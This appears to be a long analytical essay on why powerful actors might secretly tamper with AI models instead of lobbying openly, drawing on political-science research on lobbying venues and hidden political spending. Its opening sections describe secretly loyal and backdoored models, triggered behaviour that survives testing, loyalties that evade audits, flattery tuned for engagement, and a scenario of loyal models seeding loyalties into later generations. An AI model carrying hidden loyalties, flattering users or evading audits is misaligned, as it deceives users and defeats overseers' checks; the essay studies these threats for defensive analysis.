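# When powerful actors would rather tamper with AI models in secret than seek influence openly

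## Open influence, hidden influence and control over AI models

Companies, governments and rich individuals try to shape public decisions, and democracies mostly allow it. They hire lobbyists, give to campaigns, answer consultations and buy advertisements, and disclosure rules let journalists and rivals see at least part of this. AI models give them another way to exert influence. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about candidates and laws, officials use them to draft and summarise, and programmers have them write whole pieces of software. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In the United States, 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to an Ernst & Young figure cited in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee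 and Aarne, 2026), a study of how to protect AI systems from secret changes. Anyone who can secretly alter a widely used model has some influence over all the work people do with it. When would a powerful actor prefer secret tampering to open lobbying?

### Open influence and its channels

Open political influence means trying to shape public decisions in ways that outsiders can see or that the law requires the actor to disclose, such as registered lobbying, declared donations, public comments and campaigns. There are three main channels, or places where an actor seeks influence.

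In the legislative channel the target is a law. A dairy farmers' association sends its lobbyist to members of the agriculture committee before they vote on a subsidy bill. In the regulatory channel the law already exists and an agency is filling in the details, so a power company files a comment on a draft emissions limit and the agency posts it online. Informal contact needs no procedure at all: a hotel owner who has known the mayor for years brings up a zoning decision over lunch. (Courts are a further channel, for actors who would rather sue than persuade.)

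The lunch is hard to classify because it counts as open influence where officials have to log such meetings, but elsewhere nobody except those present may ever hear of it. The examples differ in traceability, which is how easily outsiders can link an act of influence to the actor behind it and to its target. The power company's comment has the company's name on it, while the hotel owner's remark leaves no record unless somebody talks.

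### How a model gets its behaviour

An AI model can also be a channel for influence, because somebody decides how it behaves. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls its updates, shapes a chatbot's answers in stages rather than programming them line by line.

A developer first collects and filters an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network (the "weights") whenever the model makes mistakes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers have found that how developers curate pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do.

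Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, rewarding the answers it wants and penalising those it doesn't. This stage determines much of how a chatbot behaves, including what it refuses to do.

Finally, the developer places standing instructions before a conversation, and the model gives them priority over what the user types. OpenAI calls these system messages. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that users and the businesses that build products on its models may not know these messages exist. After release, the developer keeps adjusting the model and the software around it.

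These stages differ enormously in cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas rewriting a standing instruction costs almost nothing. The report also found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and deploy most advanced models. Some of this secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets, but it would hide tampering equally well.

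### Who can change a model

Five kinds of actor can reach one or more of these stages.

| Actor | Way in | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leaders | Authority over every stage; often the power to override security controls | Employees who notice, and the law |
| The developer's staff | Hands-on work with data, training and weights | The limits of each person's access; criminal prosecution |
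| A government with leverage over the developer | Laws, contracts, licences, pressure on executives | The developer may refuse, or publish the demand |
| A foreign intelligence service | Recruited employees, network intrusion | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Outsiders who publish text | Public pages that models later learn from | No control over whether the text gets through filtering or has the intended effect |

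Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. Among insiders they single out executives, who can present unusual access as a business need and may have a say in the internal review meant to catch them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, gives a similar ranking and estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates among senior officials in adversarial states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

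These lists omit ordinary criminals. Banerjee and Aarne exclude them, arguing that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort, which suggests that the people worth worrying about want influence more than money. Business customers can instruct a model only inside their own products and within limits the developer sets, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes for OpenAI.

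An outsider, such as an oil company or a billionaire with no stake in any developer, can only publish text and hope it influences a model. For anything more precise, they need an accomplice inside the developer, which creates a hold-up problem. The accomplice can demand more money later, and the buyer can hardly complain to a court, because neither side can enforce the deal or admit to it.

### Manipulation, disclosed shaping and mistakes

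Covert model manipulation means deliberately changing what an AI model says or does to serve a particular actor, without telling users, customers or overseers. The principal is the person or body whose interests the manipulated model serves.

Several things resemble hidden influence but fall outside the definition. Changing a model's behaviour under a published rule, law or company policy is disclosed shaping, however objectionable the rule. A bias caused by carelessly chosen data is an honest error. A developer that shortens its chatbot's answers because customers prefer them short has made an ordinary product choice, even though it profits. The boundary between product choices and hidden influence is unclear, however. A chatbot tuned to flatter people so that they stay longer serves the developer at the user's expense, and few companies would announce it. The boundary is unclear enough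 to require explicit commitments, such as OpenAI's in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

Three cases show how the definition works.

If a developer publishes a rule that its model will set out the main positions on a contested political question and take no side, that is disclosed shaping. Critics may find the rule slanted, because people disagree about what neutrality is, but they can read it and challenge it. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude on a published constitution whose content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). In March 2026 OpenAI restated a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That October it reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An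 updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

Published rules offer limited guarantees. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its rules that the public text might not include every detail, and it encouraged but did not require businesses building on its models to be equally transparent. Still, a written rule gives outsiders a standard for checking a model's behavior. If the model departs from the rule, the developer has to explain a fault or a breach and cannot dismiss the departure as a matter of taste.

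Now suppose the same model consistently plays down a fraud suit against the developer's owner when asked about it, and no published rule mentions the subject. If somebody at the company arranged this, it is covert manipulation with the owner as principal. If the model picked up the habit from a mass of flattering press coverage in its training data, it is an honest error. The answers could be identical in both cases, so outsiders would need other evidence of intent. OpenAI admits that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts its own rules, and any developer could truthfully say the same, which gives the owner a plausible excuse. The owner could also have avoided the charge of covert manipulation by publishing a policy that the model does not discuss the owner's lawsuits, which would be embarrassing but disclosed.

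The third case, from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is a hypothetical model that somebody has trained to serve Kim Jong Un. It is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries, but in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions it nudges people towards the North Korean government's framing. No product reason could explain this behaviour, and it is unlikely to be an accident. The developer may well be deceived too.

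### Secret loyalty and the three grades

The North Korean example is a secret loyalty, meaning an undisclosed disposition to advance a principal's interests that someone deliberately put into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the term so far. It defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions "advance the interests of a specific actor" without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes explicit that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which excludes accidental loyalties.

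Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalty with overt loyalty, such as a directive in a model spec. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that anyone can read about. A secret loyalty is meant to avoid those checks, so Kwon and colleagues argue that it needs technical defences. They also classify secret loyalties by how widely they are active, from a single narrow trigger to constant attention to every conversation, and by how much freedom the model has in serving the principal, from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful at the moment.

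Banerjee and Aarne sort the possibilities into three grades instead:

- **Broad bias.** The model leans one way on political subjects wherever they come up, for instance towards the Chinese Communist Party. They consider this the least worrying grade, because a tester can find it by asking about the same subjects over and over.
- **Triggered behaviour.** The model acts normally until it meets a particular phrase or setting, and then does something its principal wants, such as writing insecure code. Specialists call this a backdoor. It can lie dormant through testing, and it is already technically feasible.
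- **Loyalty.** The model works towards the principal's goals on its own initiative across many situations, with no trigger, and adapts to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence for this, but might soon.

The two papers use "secret loyalty" differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for their top grade, while Kwon and colleagues also apply it to a model that does its principal one fixed favour in response to one narrow trigger. Even a broad bias would fit their definition if someone had secretly put it there to benefit a principal. The wider usage better suits a question about incentives, because a principal who gets the favour has little reason to care how much planning the model did. Kwon and colleagues also report that researchers can train proof-of-concept loyalties that evade audits conducted without access to a model's internals.

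### What an actor wants, and what it has to weigh

The most obvious target is public opinion, and a slight, broad bias in a model that talks to millions of voters would be enough. Officials are a smaller but more valuable audience. Banerjee and Aarne imagine policymakers receiving briefings that systematically favour an adversary, and intelligence analysts relying on a system that underestimates the adversary's strength. An actor may also want a model to favour it in work that people use without reading closely. For example, a ministry's AI-written comparison of bids might rank one supplier slightly too high, or a program might contain a weakness that only the actor knows about.

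Secret tampering can also offer a kind of lasting power that lobbying cannot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the head of an AI company could direct an obedient AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until loyal systems were running parts of the military. The scenario depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the benefit of controlling a model, and so the incentive to tamper with it, grows as the model becomes more capable and people give it more autonomy.

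An actor choosing between lobbying and tampering has to compare how much each would gain it if the attempt worked, how likely the attempt is to work, and how long the influence would last. It also has to compare the cost of each attempt, the legal penalty, and the backlash from voters, customers, employees or other governments.

The penalty and most of the backlash for a hidden act come only with exposure, when the act becomes public or an authority learns of it. The exposure rate is the chance per unit of time that a still-hidden act is exposed. At a steady rate of 10% a year, an act has about a 59% chance of staying hidden for five years. Exposure alone may not deter anyone, however. The essay on secretly loyal AIs points out that deterrence requires a credible response as well as credible detection, and a state that expects only a diplomatic protest may accept a high exposure rate.

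Powerful actors can also seek conventional influence in secret, for example by making undisclosed donations or paying a supposedly independent group to campaign for them. An actor that mainly wants to avoid publicity can do this without tampering with a model, often through lawyers and consultants it already employs. Secretly manipulating a model therefore makes sense for an actor only if it has advantages over both hidden donations and open lobbying. Someone who owns a developer can also shape its models openly, by publishing their preferences as company policy and accepting the criticism.

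## How interest groups choose between legislatures, regulators and informal contact

Nobody has data on actors who weighed lobbying against tampering with an AI model. The closest evidence is forty years of research on how companies, unions and campaign groups divide their effort among the ordinary channels of influence, a decision political scientists call "venue choice". Most of this research concerns Washington, where Congress, the agencies and the courts can each change a policy, and where disclosure law produces records that researchers can count.

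### Where the next month of lobbying buys most

The usual starting point is John Chubb's 1983 book *Interest Groups and the Bureaucracy*. As Greene and Heberlig (2002) explain in *Finding the Weak Link*, Chubb argued that a group goes where it can have the greatest marginal impact on policy at the lowest marginal cost. A group therefore compares what one more month of a lobbyist's time would achieve in each venue, rather than which venue is more powerful overall.

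Suppose a trade association gets 10 points of policy change from its first month of work on Congress, 6 from the second, 3 from the third and 1 from the fourth. Successive months at an agency would bring 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the association has only one month, it goes to Congress. If it has four, it gives two to each, because both months at the agency (5 and 4) bring more than a third month in Congress (3). It turns to the weaker channel once it has used up the best opportunities in the stronger one.

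Chubb expected most groups to gain the most by lobbying the legislature, since a new law can change the status quo dramatically. Once the law exists, each further hour spent lobbying the agency that carries it out achieves less. Chubb therefore expected only groups with a lot of money, especially businesses, to put much effort into lobbying agencies.

Greene and Heberlig tested this with a 1985 survey in which 729 membership organisations rated the importance of lobbying Congress, lobbying agencies and going to court on a six-point scale. Congress and the agencies each scored 4.4, and litigation scored 2.4. Groups with larger staffs were more active in all three but did not lean towards agencies, contrary to Chubb's prediction about money. For-profit groups did lean towards agencies, as predicted, while citizen groups leaned towards Congress, probably because a visible fight helps them keep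 their members. But the survey left out companies that lobby on their own account, and the statistical models explained how active a group was much better than which venue it favoured.

Later work suggests that Chubb underrated the agencies. Hye Young You's *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014) analysed 633,731 lobbying reports and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills between 1998 and 2012 took place after Congress had passed them. The standard theories don't readily explain this. *Ex Post Lobbying*, also by You, points out that they all assume groups lobby before the vote, whether to buy votes, inform legislators or help friendly ones with their work.

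You's explanation is that firms bargain over private benefits when regulators interpret the law's unclear provisions. A tax credit for clean fuel, for example, helps a whole industry, so each firm would like its competitors to pay for the campaign. But a firm will pay on its own to lobby over whether its particular fuel counts as clean. In a later article, You found that groups with more resources lobby for new laws while those with fewer concentrate on implementation, which is roughly the reverse of what Chubb predicted.

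The value of a lobbying channel also depends on how much power the officials it reaches have. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling offers a rough test. It immediately reduced agencies' power by ending the Chevron doctrine, under which American judges had deferred for forty years to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Lowry and Volkova (2024), in *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats*, found that the share prices of firms that had lobbied agencies reacted more negatively to the decision than those of other firms. Investors apparently thought that relationships with regulators were worth less after the ruling weakened the agencies.

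### Two formal versions of the choice

Legislators and officials react to who approaches them, but Chubb's principle leaves this out and treats each venue as turning effort into policy mechanically. *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty, 2005) models these reactions as a game.

The game has three players: an interest group, an agency official and a legislator. Each has a favourite policy, which depends on some fact about the world, such as how dangerous a chemical is. The group and the official know the fact. The legislator does not, but can find out by paying a cost, which Boehmke and colleagues describe as holding hearings. An existing policy stays in force unless the group asks someone to change it. Play then runs as follows:

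1. The group learns the fact and approaches the legislator, the official or nobody.
2. If it approaches the official, the official enacts the policy that the official likes best, given the fact.
3. If it approaches the legislator, the legislator decides whether to hold hearings and then enacts the policy that looks best on what the legislator knows.

The group looks ahead to these reactions. Leaving aside cases where it prefers the existing policy, it goes to the legislator if

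$$p\,u(x_L) + (1-p)\,u(\tilde{x}_L) > u(x_B)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the legislator holds hearings, *x_L* is the policy an informed legislator would choose, *x̃_L* is the policy an uninformed one would choose, *x_B* is the policy the official chooses, and *u* is how much the group likes each policy.

Suppose a chemical company wants a strictness of 30 on a scale of 100 and the current rule stands at 60. An official would choose 42. A legislator would choose 35 if informed by hearings and 55 otherwise. If the company's loss is the distance from 30, its loss is 12 with the official, 5 with the legislator if there are hearings, and 25 if there aren't. The company should choose the legislator only if the chance of hearings is above 65%. Whether the legislature is the better or worse venue depends on whether it holds hearings.

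A legislator can learn something from a group's decision to lobby the legislature instead of the agency, even before the lobbyist presents any evidence. That information can be reason enough to hold hearings when an expert agency already has the authority to act. Legislatures may even gain from giving power to an agency that disagrees with them, because the disagreement sorts groups more sharply between the two venues. *Delegation and Lobbying*, a 2025 review of this literature, also covers research on the reverse effect, in which the prospect of lobbying changes what legislatures are willing to delegate.

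Courts also affect this choice. De Figueiredo and de Figueiredo (2002), in *The Allocation of Resources by Interest Groups*, modelled competing groups that lobby an agency while it writes a rule, knowing that the rule may be challenged in court. Judges who strongly favour the status quo are likely to strike down a new rule whatever it contains, so a group has little reason to pay for a better one. In their model, lobbying shrinks as courts become more biased towards the status quo and may stop altogether. Wealthier groups spend more on lobbying. When courts respond less to the money that groups put into a case, lobbying may increase or decrease, depending on which outcome the judges favour.

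In both games, the value of a channel depends on what happens after an interest group uses it. A favourable rule is worth little if a court will overturn it, and lobbying Congress can backfire if it leads legislators to look into the issue and find that they disagree with the group.

### Friends, enemies and open doors

Groups would presumably rather deal with people who agree with them. *Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints* (Gause and Lorenz, 2024) reports that Thomas Holyoke's 2003 work on lobbying across several venues found groups less likely to lobby where hostile interests dominate. Gause and Lorenz's own data show that groups also tend to lobby allies in government. A group was about 5.5 percentage points less likely to lobby Congress alone when its views were much further from those of the nearest majority in Congress than from the president's.

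Holyoke, Brown and Henig (2012), in *Shopping in the political arena*, surveyed charter school advocates in three American states. Agreement with lawmakers mattered, but most advocates were also drawn to any venue that was actively working on the issue. Limited resources restricted how many venues they could cover.

Greene and Heberlig found that groups that saw important elected officials as opponents put more weight on Congress relative to the agencies. These groups appear to have confronted their opponents rather than avoided them. Conflict with other groups raised activity in every venue.

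The two patterns fit together if one separates efforts to gain something new from efforts to protect what a group already has. A group can take a new request to whichever venue is most sympathetic, but it has to respond to a threat where the threat arises, because allies at an agency will not stop a hostile committee from working on a bill. Greene and Heberlig note that most groups spend most of their effort on monitoring and defence, so groups may have less freedom to choose than the phrase "venue choice" suggests.

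A win in a friendly venue does not always last. *Lobbying Across Venues*, a study of four policy processes in California, traced who lobbied as each issue moved between the legislature, the executive, the courts and the ballot. Groups that had lost were more likely than the winners to mobilise later if the process changed venue.

### Private contact before a rule exists

Informal contact is the channel that most resembles secret influence, and the best evidence on it comes from American rulemaking. An agency drafts a proposal, publishes it and takes written comments, then issues a binding rule. Once the proposal is published, the agency has to put the material it receives on a public docket, and many departments largely block private conversations about the rule, which lawyers call "ex parte" contacts. No similar restrictions apply while the agency is still drafting. Ex parte contacts at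 that stage are mostly legal, and nobody has to write them down.

Lobbyists have long believed that informal contact matters most. The energy lobbyists whom Chubb interviewed regarded it as clearly the most effective way to influence oil regulation. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2011) was the first study to measure its influence quantitatively.

Yackee studied 19 rules from seven transport agencies. Each rule had begun with an early notice in which the agency raised an idea and asked for comments, and these comments supplied a list of interested parties. Researchers read a sample of 230 comments and coded whether each commenter wanted more regulation, less, or about the same, and whether the agency's next document moved in that direction. They then telephoned the commenters and asked the 133 who agreed to take part whether they had communicated with officials outside the written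 comment.

Of the 126 who answered that question, 49 had made private contact, mostly face to face. Their predicted chance of getting the shift they wanted was 0.82, compared with 0.58 for those without private contact. The difference remained when Yackee controlled for approaches to members of Congress, plans to go to court and the perceived influence of the written comment. Private contact also seemed to help groups that wanted a rule withdrawn, although only seven of the rules were withdrawn.

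This is a large effect, but there are reasons to discount it. Officials may return the calls of people whose requests they already find reasonable, so the agreement may lead to the call rather than result from it. The coding also captures only the broad direction of a change, while a lobbyist who wants one specific exemption cares about much more than direction. Finally, the two estimates have wide 90% ranges, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.72 to 0.90.

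Of the people making these calls, 39% were from government bodies, chiefly state transport departments, and 31% were from businesses. The government callers also rated their own influence highest, at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for business callers.

Yackee's explanation is that officials need information and help that outsiders can provide. A proposed rule contains many pages of technical detail, and the agency is short of data and warnings about who will object. People who made private contact were much more likely than others to have given the agency studies or draft wording. In a conversation, they can also answer an official's doubts immediately. Whatever gets into the proposal tends to stay, partly because courts dislike final rules that differ greatly from the published draft.

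Yackee could find only people who had also filed a public comment, so the study misses anyone who lobbied purely in private. Yackee thinks there are few such people because, as Chubb had already said, groups file comments to put their position on the record in case they later want to sue.

### Quiet issues and loud ones

If private contact works, business may do best when few voters are paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the best-known case for this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Managers know far more than legislators or journalists about subjects such as corporate takeover rules, and few voters would reward a politician for mastering the details in order to overrule them, so business tends to win. When voters start to care, politicians have a reason to listen to others, and managers' expertise counts for less.

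Evidence from the European Union supports part of this. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compiled a dataset on the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on EU legislation. They argue that business is less successful overall than citizen groups, but can protect its interests when conflict among interest groups is low or when the European Parliament has a restricted role.

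However, an issue can cause conflict without attracting public attention. Two industries may fight over an obscure standard for ship engines without any newspaper covering it. *The Structure of Opposition in Public Policy Debate* (Hojnacki 2004) questions a similar assumption in lobbying research, that conflict increases with the number of participants. If business fears opponents, low public attention helps only to the extent that the opponents aren't paying attention either.

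Business can also win when an issue gets a lot of public attention. Keller's *Forging a New SME-compromise* examines the European banking reforms that followed the financial crisis. Media attention was high and many more people than usual had joined the debate, so the quiet-politics argument would predict that lobbyists would do badly. They nevertheless won lower capital requirements for loans to small and medium-sized firms. It presumably helped that the visible beneficiaries were small businesses and not banks, and a lobby with less popular beneficiaries might have struggled. This is a single case, so it can't show how often business wins despite public attention.

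Public attention also affects where groups lobby, and the richest groups don't necessarily turn to less visible channels when it rises. Gause and Lorenz measured attention to an issue area by the share of Americans who told Gallup that the country's most important problem was in that area. As that share rose, groups with the fewest lobbyists became about 4 points less likely to lobby Congress alone and almost as much more likely to lobby only the executive branch. Groups with the most lobbyists instead concentrated on Congress. Gause and Lorenz suggest that rich groups can afford to lobby harder when the public is watching legislators, while poorer ones may turn to protest and publicity.

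### Do groups switch channels or add them?

People often talk as though interest groups that are blocked from one channel of influence will simply turn to another. Economists call such channels substitutes, meaning that a group doing more in one does less in another. Channels are complements if work in one makes work in the other more valuable.

*Business as usual* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty, 2013) uses federal and state data to compare interest-group registrations for legislative and administrative lobbying. The vast majority of groups lobbied the legislature, and a large proportion also lobbied the bureaucracy. Policy areas with a lot of lobbying in one venue also had a lot in the other, and business dominated administrative lobbying at least as much as legislative lobbying. These patterns suggest that active groups lobby the bureaucracy in addition to the legislature.

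Gause and Lorenz found that lobbying Congress was strongly negatively associated with lobbying the executive branch, after controlling for other factors. They examined about 1.1 million records from federal lobbying disclosures between 2008 and 2016, each covering one registrant's work for one client on one issue in one quarter. Congress appeared in 76% of the records, the executive branch in 40% and both in only 16%.

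Much of that result follows from how Gause and Lorenz selected their data. They dropped reports that named no target, so every record that lacks Congress must contain the executive branch. If you toss two fair coins many times and discard every double tails, the second coin shows heads in all the remaining tosses where the first shows tails, but in only about half of those where the first shows heads. Heads on one coin now seems to make heads on the other less likely, although neither coin affects the other. In the same way, 100% of the records without Congress include the executive branch, compared with about 21% of those with Congress.

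Counting each lobbying record separately can also hide a company's use of more than one venue. If a drug company hires a lobbying firm for Congress and sends its own staff to the regulator, that produces two records with one venue each, although the company is using both. Clients may divide the work this way, since outside lobbying firms were over 20 percentage points more likely than clients reporting their own lobbying to target Congress alone.

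Gause and Lorenz's finding about resources is more informative. A large increase in the number of lobbyists on an issue (two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the chance that a group lobbied both branches. No other factor had as strong an association. Well-staffed groups also responded to congressional hearings by extending their lobbying to the executive branch. This suggests that a group with few resources has to choose where to lobby and can add targets as its resources grow, as the invented trade association did when it had four months instead of one.

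It is harder to tell whether the channels are complements in the stricter sense, because rich groups use all of them more. The clearest example of complements is lobbyists who file a public comment to protect their right to sue, which gives them a fallback if private conversations fail. Hidden activity could also change the totals. Gause and Lorenz cite an estimate that about as many people lobby for clients without registering as there are registered lobbyists, and nobody knows how registered and unregistered lobbying relate.

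### What carries over to AI models

Chubb's principle should apply to AI models with little change. A company with a hundred lobbyists gains little from hiring one more, so a channel it has never used may look attractive even if that channel is weaker overall. But tampering is hard to start, because an outsider usually needs an accomplice inside the developer. The evidence on resources therefore suggests that outsiders who tamper will mostly be rich actors who already lobby heavily, and that they will keep lobbying after they start tampering. The head of a developer is an exception, because someone who already controls the model can start with little difficulty.

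Lobbying officials and secretly altering a model both require access, but different people have it. Yackee's callers reached officials because they had data and draft wording that the officials needed. Someone who alters a model has nothing to offer its users and doesn't need their cooperation, only access to the model's training or standing instructions. An AI executive with few friends in government has that access, but the state transport departments that did so well in Yackee's interviews don't.

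Yackee's work also suggests that a slanted model might matter most when officials use it to draft a rule, because the slant would enter the proposal before any opponent had a chance to comment. Opponents could still attack the text once the agency published it, but they would blame the agency.

Political opposition can make secretly tampering with AI models either more or less attractive. An actor with opponents in Congress, the agencies and the courts has an obvious reason to look for another way to gain influence. But if most lobbying is defensive, much of it has to happen at a particular place and time. An oil company facing a hostile bill in committee this month can't wait for a chatbot to change public opinion.

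If the quiet-politics argument is right, a manipulator would favour dull subjects, where few people have firm views. A skewed answer about bank capital would annoy fewer readers than one about abortion. But the European evidence is a reason not to rely on this. A bank's competitors and critics know a great deal about capital requirements and also use chatbots.

The biggest difference between lobbying and tampering with a model is that a model has no authority to set policy. In Boehmke and colleagues' game, whoever the group approaches then sets the policy. A chatbot can only influence a voter, an official or a programmer, who may ignore it or ask someone else, so tampering adds a step at which the attempt can fail.

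Changing a model also requires no set procedure. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and a judge can check the docket afterwards, but a developer can change its model without consulting anyone who might object or keeping a record they could inspect. The manipulator therefore lacks the protections lobbyists have, since nobody can appeal to a court because a developer has retrained a model and removed a secret favour. But the manipulator also avoids the main risk of lobbying, which is that a legislator who is visited by a lobbyist learns that something is at stake and may hold hearings. A legislator who reads a slightly slanted summary has no idea that anyone has tried to influence them.

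## When firms and states hide their influence

Firms and states have many ways to hide their influence without tampering with an AI model. Companies pay nonprofits that keep their donors' names private, and intelligence services give cash to friendly parties abroad. Many of these actors could have lobbied or campaigned openly, so their decisions to hide are the closest recorded parallel to a decision to tamper with a model. The records are incomplete because the best-hidden cases never reach researchers, and much of the evidence they do have comes from leaks, defectors and archives that opened decades later.

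### What a firm gains by hiding

In *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness*, Jia, Markus and Werner (2023) try to explain why firms that obey the law still conceal their political activity. They distinguish organisational concealment, in which someone else acts for the firm, from informational concealment, in which the firm manipulates public information to hide its lobbying. A soft drinks company could hide its role by funding a think tank to attack a sugar tax. Or it could send its own lobbyist and obscure the public record of what the lobbyist was there to discuss. Secretly altering a chatbot would combine both kinds of concealment, since users would not know who was behind an answer or that anyone had tried to influence them.

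The model takes the amount of political activity as given and asks how much of it the firm will hide. As Jia and colleagues put it in a 2020 version of the paper, firms hide more when hiding raises the return they expect from acting on an issue. In a much simplified form, a firm hides if

$$(q_h - q_o)\,V > c + d\,L$$

Here *V* is what the firm gains if it gets its way, *q_h* and *q_o* are its chances of getting it in secret and in the open, *c* is the cost of concealment, *d* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what exposure would cost. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $50 million to a firm that has a 20% chance of getting it openly and a 30% chance in secret. Secrecy then raises the firm's expected gain by $5 million, before costs. If concealment costs $1 million and exposure would cost $20 million, the firm should hide when the chance of exposure is 10% (a total expected cost of $3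 million) but not when it is 25% ($6 million). The example leaves out the criticism that open lobbying attracts, which would strengthen the case for hiding.

*What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at Werner's university, gives the main predictions. One, which follows directly from the inequality, is that firms hide more when concealment takes little money or effort, or when getting caught would do them little harm.

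We should also expect firms to hide their influence more on issues where they would get most of the benefit or bear most of the cost themselves. In You's example, a clean-fuel tax credit has many sponsors and a respectable public argument, but one company's request to have its own fuel counted as clean has neither. Publicizing that request would mostly alert competitors.

The last prediction is that firms hide their influence more when a lawmaker is hard to win over. A senator whose voters dislike a company risks losing their support by agreeing with it in public, and secrecy reduces that risk. Werner's example is Joe Manchin, the conservative Democrat whose vote could decide what passed an evenly divided Senate. Companies had strong reason to court Manchin, and voters could find out little about how they did it.

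These predictions come from theory and are hard to test because the activity is hidden. The theory does explain why secrecy might improve a firm's chances, which is not obvious. In the model, the official knows who is asking, and only the public does not.

### Political money without a name

American law lets firms choose among several levels of visibility when they seek political influence. The most visible is the political action committee, or PAC, a fund that usually carries the company's name but takes its money from managers, shareholders and their families. It can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, and anyone can look up the donation. Lobbying is less visible, because a firm has to report how much it spends but can describe the target very loosely. *Corporate Political Power* (Shanor, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) cites a 2019 filing in which a lobbying firm reported $30,000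 from Facebook for approaching the Senate and the House about "spectrum issues", without naming any of the 535 voting members of Congress.

Other spending leaves no public trace. In January 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies to spend their own money on election campaigning, as long as they act independently of the candidate. A company can give the money to a nonprofit group or trade association that campaigns, and nobody has to disclose the gift unless the company earmarks it for electoral activity. Americans call this dark money. A company can also hire a public relations firm to build a fake grassroots movement without having to report it, though Shanor and colleagues think the expense makes this a last resort. According to The Daily Texan's *Study from UT researcher theorizes why companies conceal political activity* (2023), Werner believes companies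 have become significantly more able to hide their political activity since 2010.

Shanor and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, firms prefer to donate openly even when they could hide it. Disclosed donations get donors better access to legislators. They also signal to investors that politicians are willing to deal with the firm in public. Shanor and colleagues cite a study which found that investors bid up the shares of firms whose PACs supported congressional candidates. Leiponen notes, however, that investors also bid up the shares of firms whose hidden donations had leaked.

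Money given openly to a candidate also buys more advertising than money given through an outside group, because broadcasters must sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rate but can charge outside groups whatever they like. And a donor who gives to an outside group loses control over how the group spends the money.

Someone who tampers with a model gives up both the access and the signal that a donation provides. A legislator who receives a donation knows whom to thank, even when the public doesn't. A slanted summary leaves the legislator owing nobody, so it can influence them only through its content.

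### Bad reputations and less traceable spending

Shanor and colleagues think politicians' fear of guilt by association pushes firms that prefer to give openly towards less visible methods. After BP's Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, the company was still willing to give, but taking its money had become embarrassing. Representative Charles Gonzalez returned a BP donation less than a month after the explosion.

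To test this, Shanor and colleagues followed the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1999 to 2009. They stopped before *Citizens United* took effect because until then PAC donations and lobbying were the main tools firms had, and both left records. Their measure of traceability was

$$\text{traceability} = \frac{\text{PAC donations}}{\text{PAC donations} + \text{lobbying spending}}$$

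A firm that gave $1 million through its PAC and spent $4 million on lobbying would score 0.2, close to the average of 0.19. The reputation ratings came from an independent research firm, which counted each company's strengths in seven areas, including the environment and the treatment of employees, and subtracted its "concerns" in those areas.

Firms one standard deviation above the mean in reputation scored about 25% higher on traceability than firms one standard deviation below it. With average traceability at 0.19, this is a modest difference, roughly that between putting 21% and 17% of recorded spending through the PAC. When a single firm's reputation improved by one standard deviation, its traceability rose by about 14%. Concerns accounted for nearly all of these differences. Firms with few concerns scored 40% higher than firms with many, while strengths made no detectable difference.

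Other patterns fit the idea that politicians are the ones avoiding open ties to firms. Spending became less traceable in election years, when an embarrassing donor does the most damage. It became more traceable when Congress was controlled by Republicans, whose voters object less to business ties. Firms that got more press coverage also tended to use less traceable methods.

Another possible explanation is that a company in disgrace faces hostile bills and investigations, so it hires more lobbyists, which lowers its traceability score even if every politician still accepts its cheques. The raw correlation between reputation and traceability is also a little worrying, because it was −0.06, close to zero and in the wrong direction. The relationship appears only after adjusting for factors such as a firm's size and past spending. Shanor and colleagues acknowledge that their main models are correlational,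 and they ran further analyses to support a causal reading, including one that treated consumer boycotts as sudden damage to a firm's reputation.

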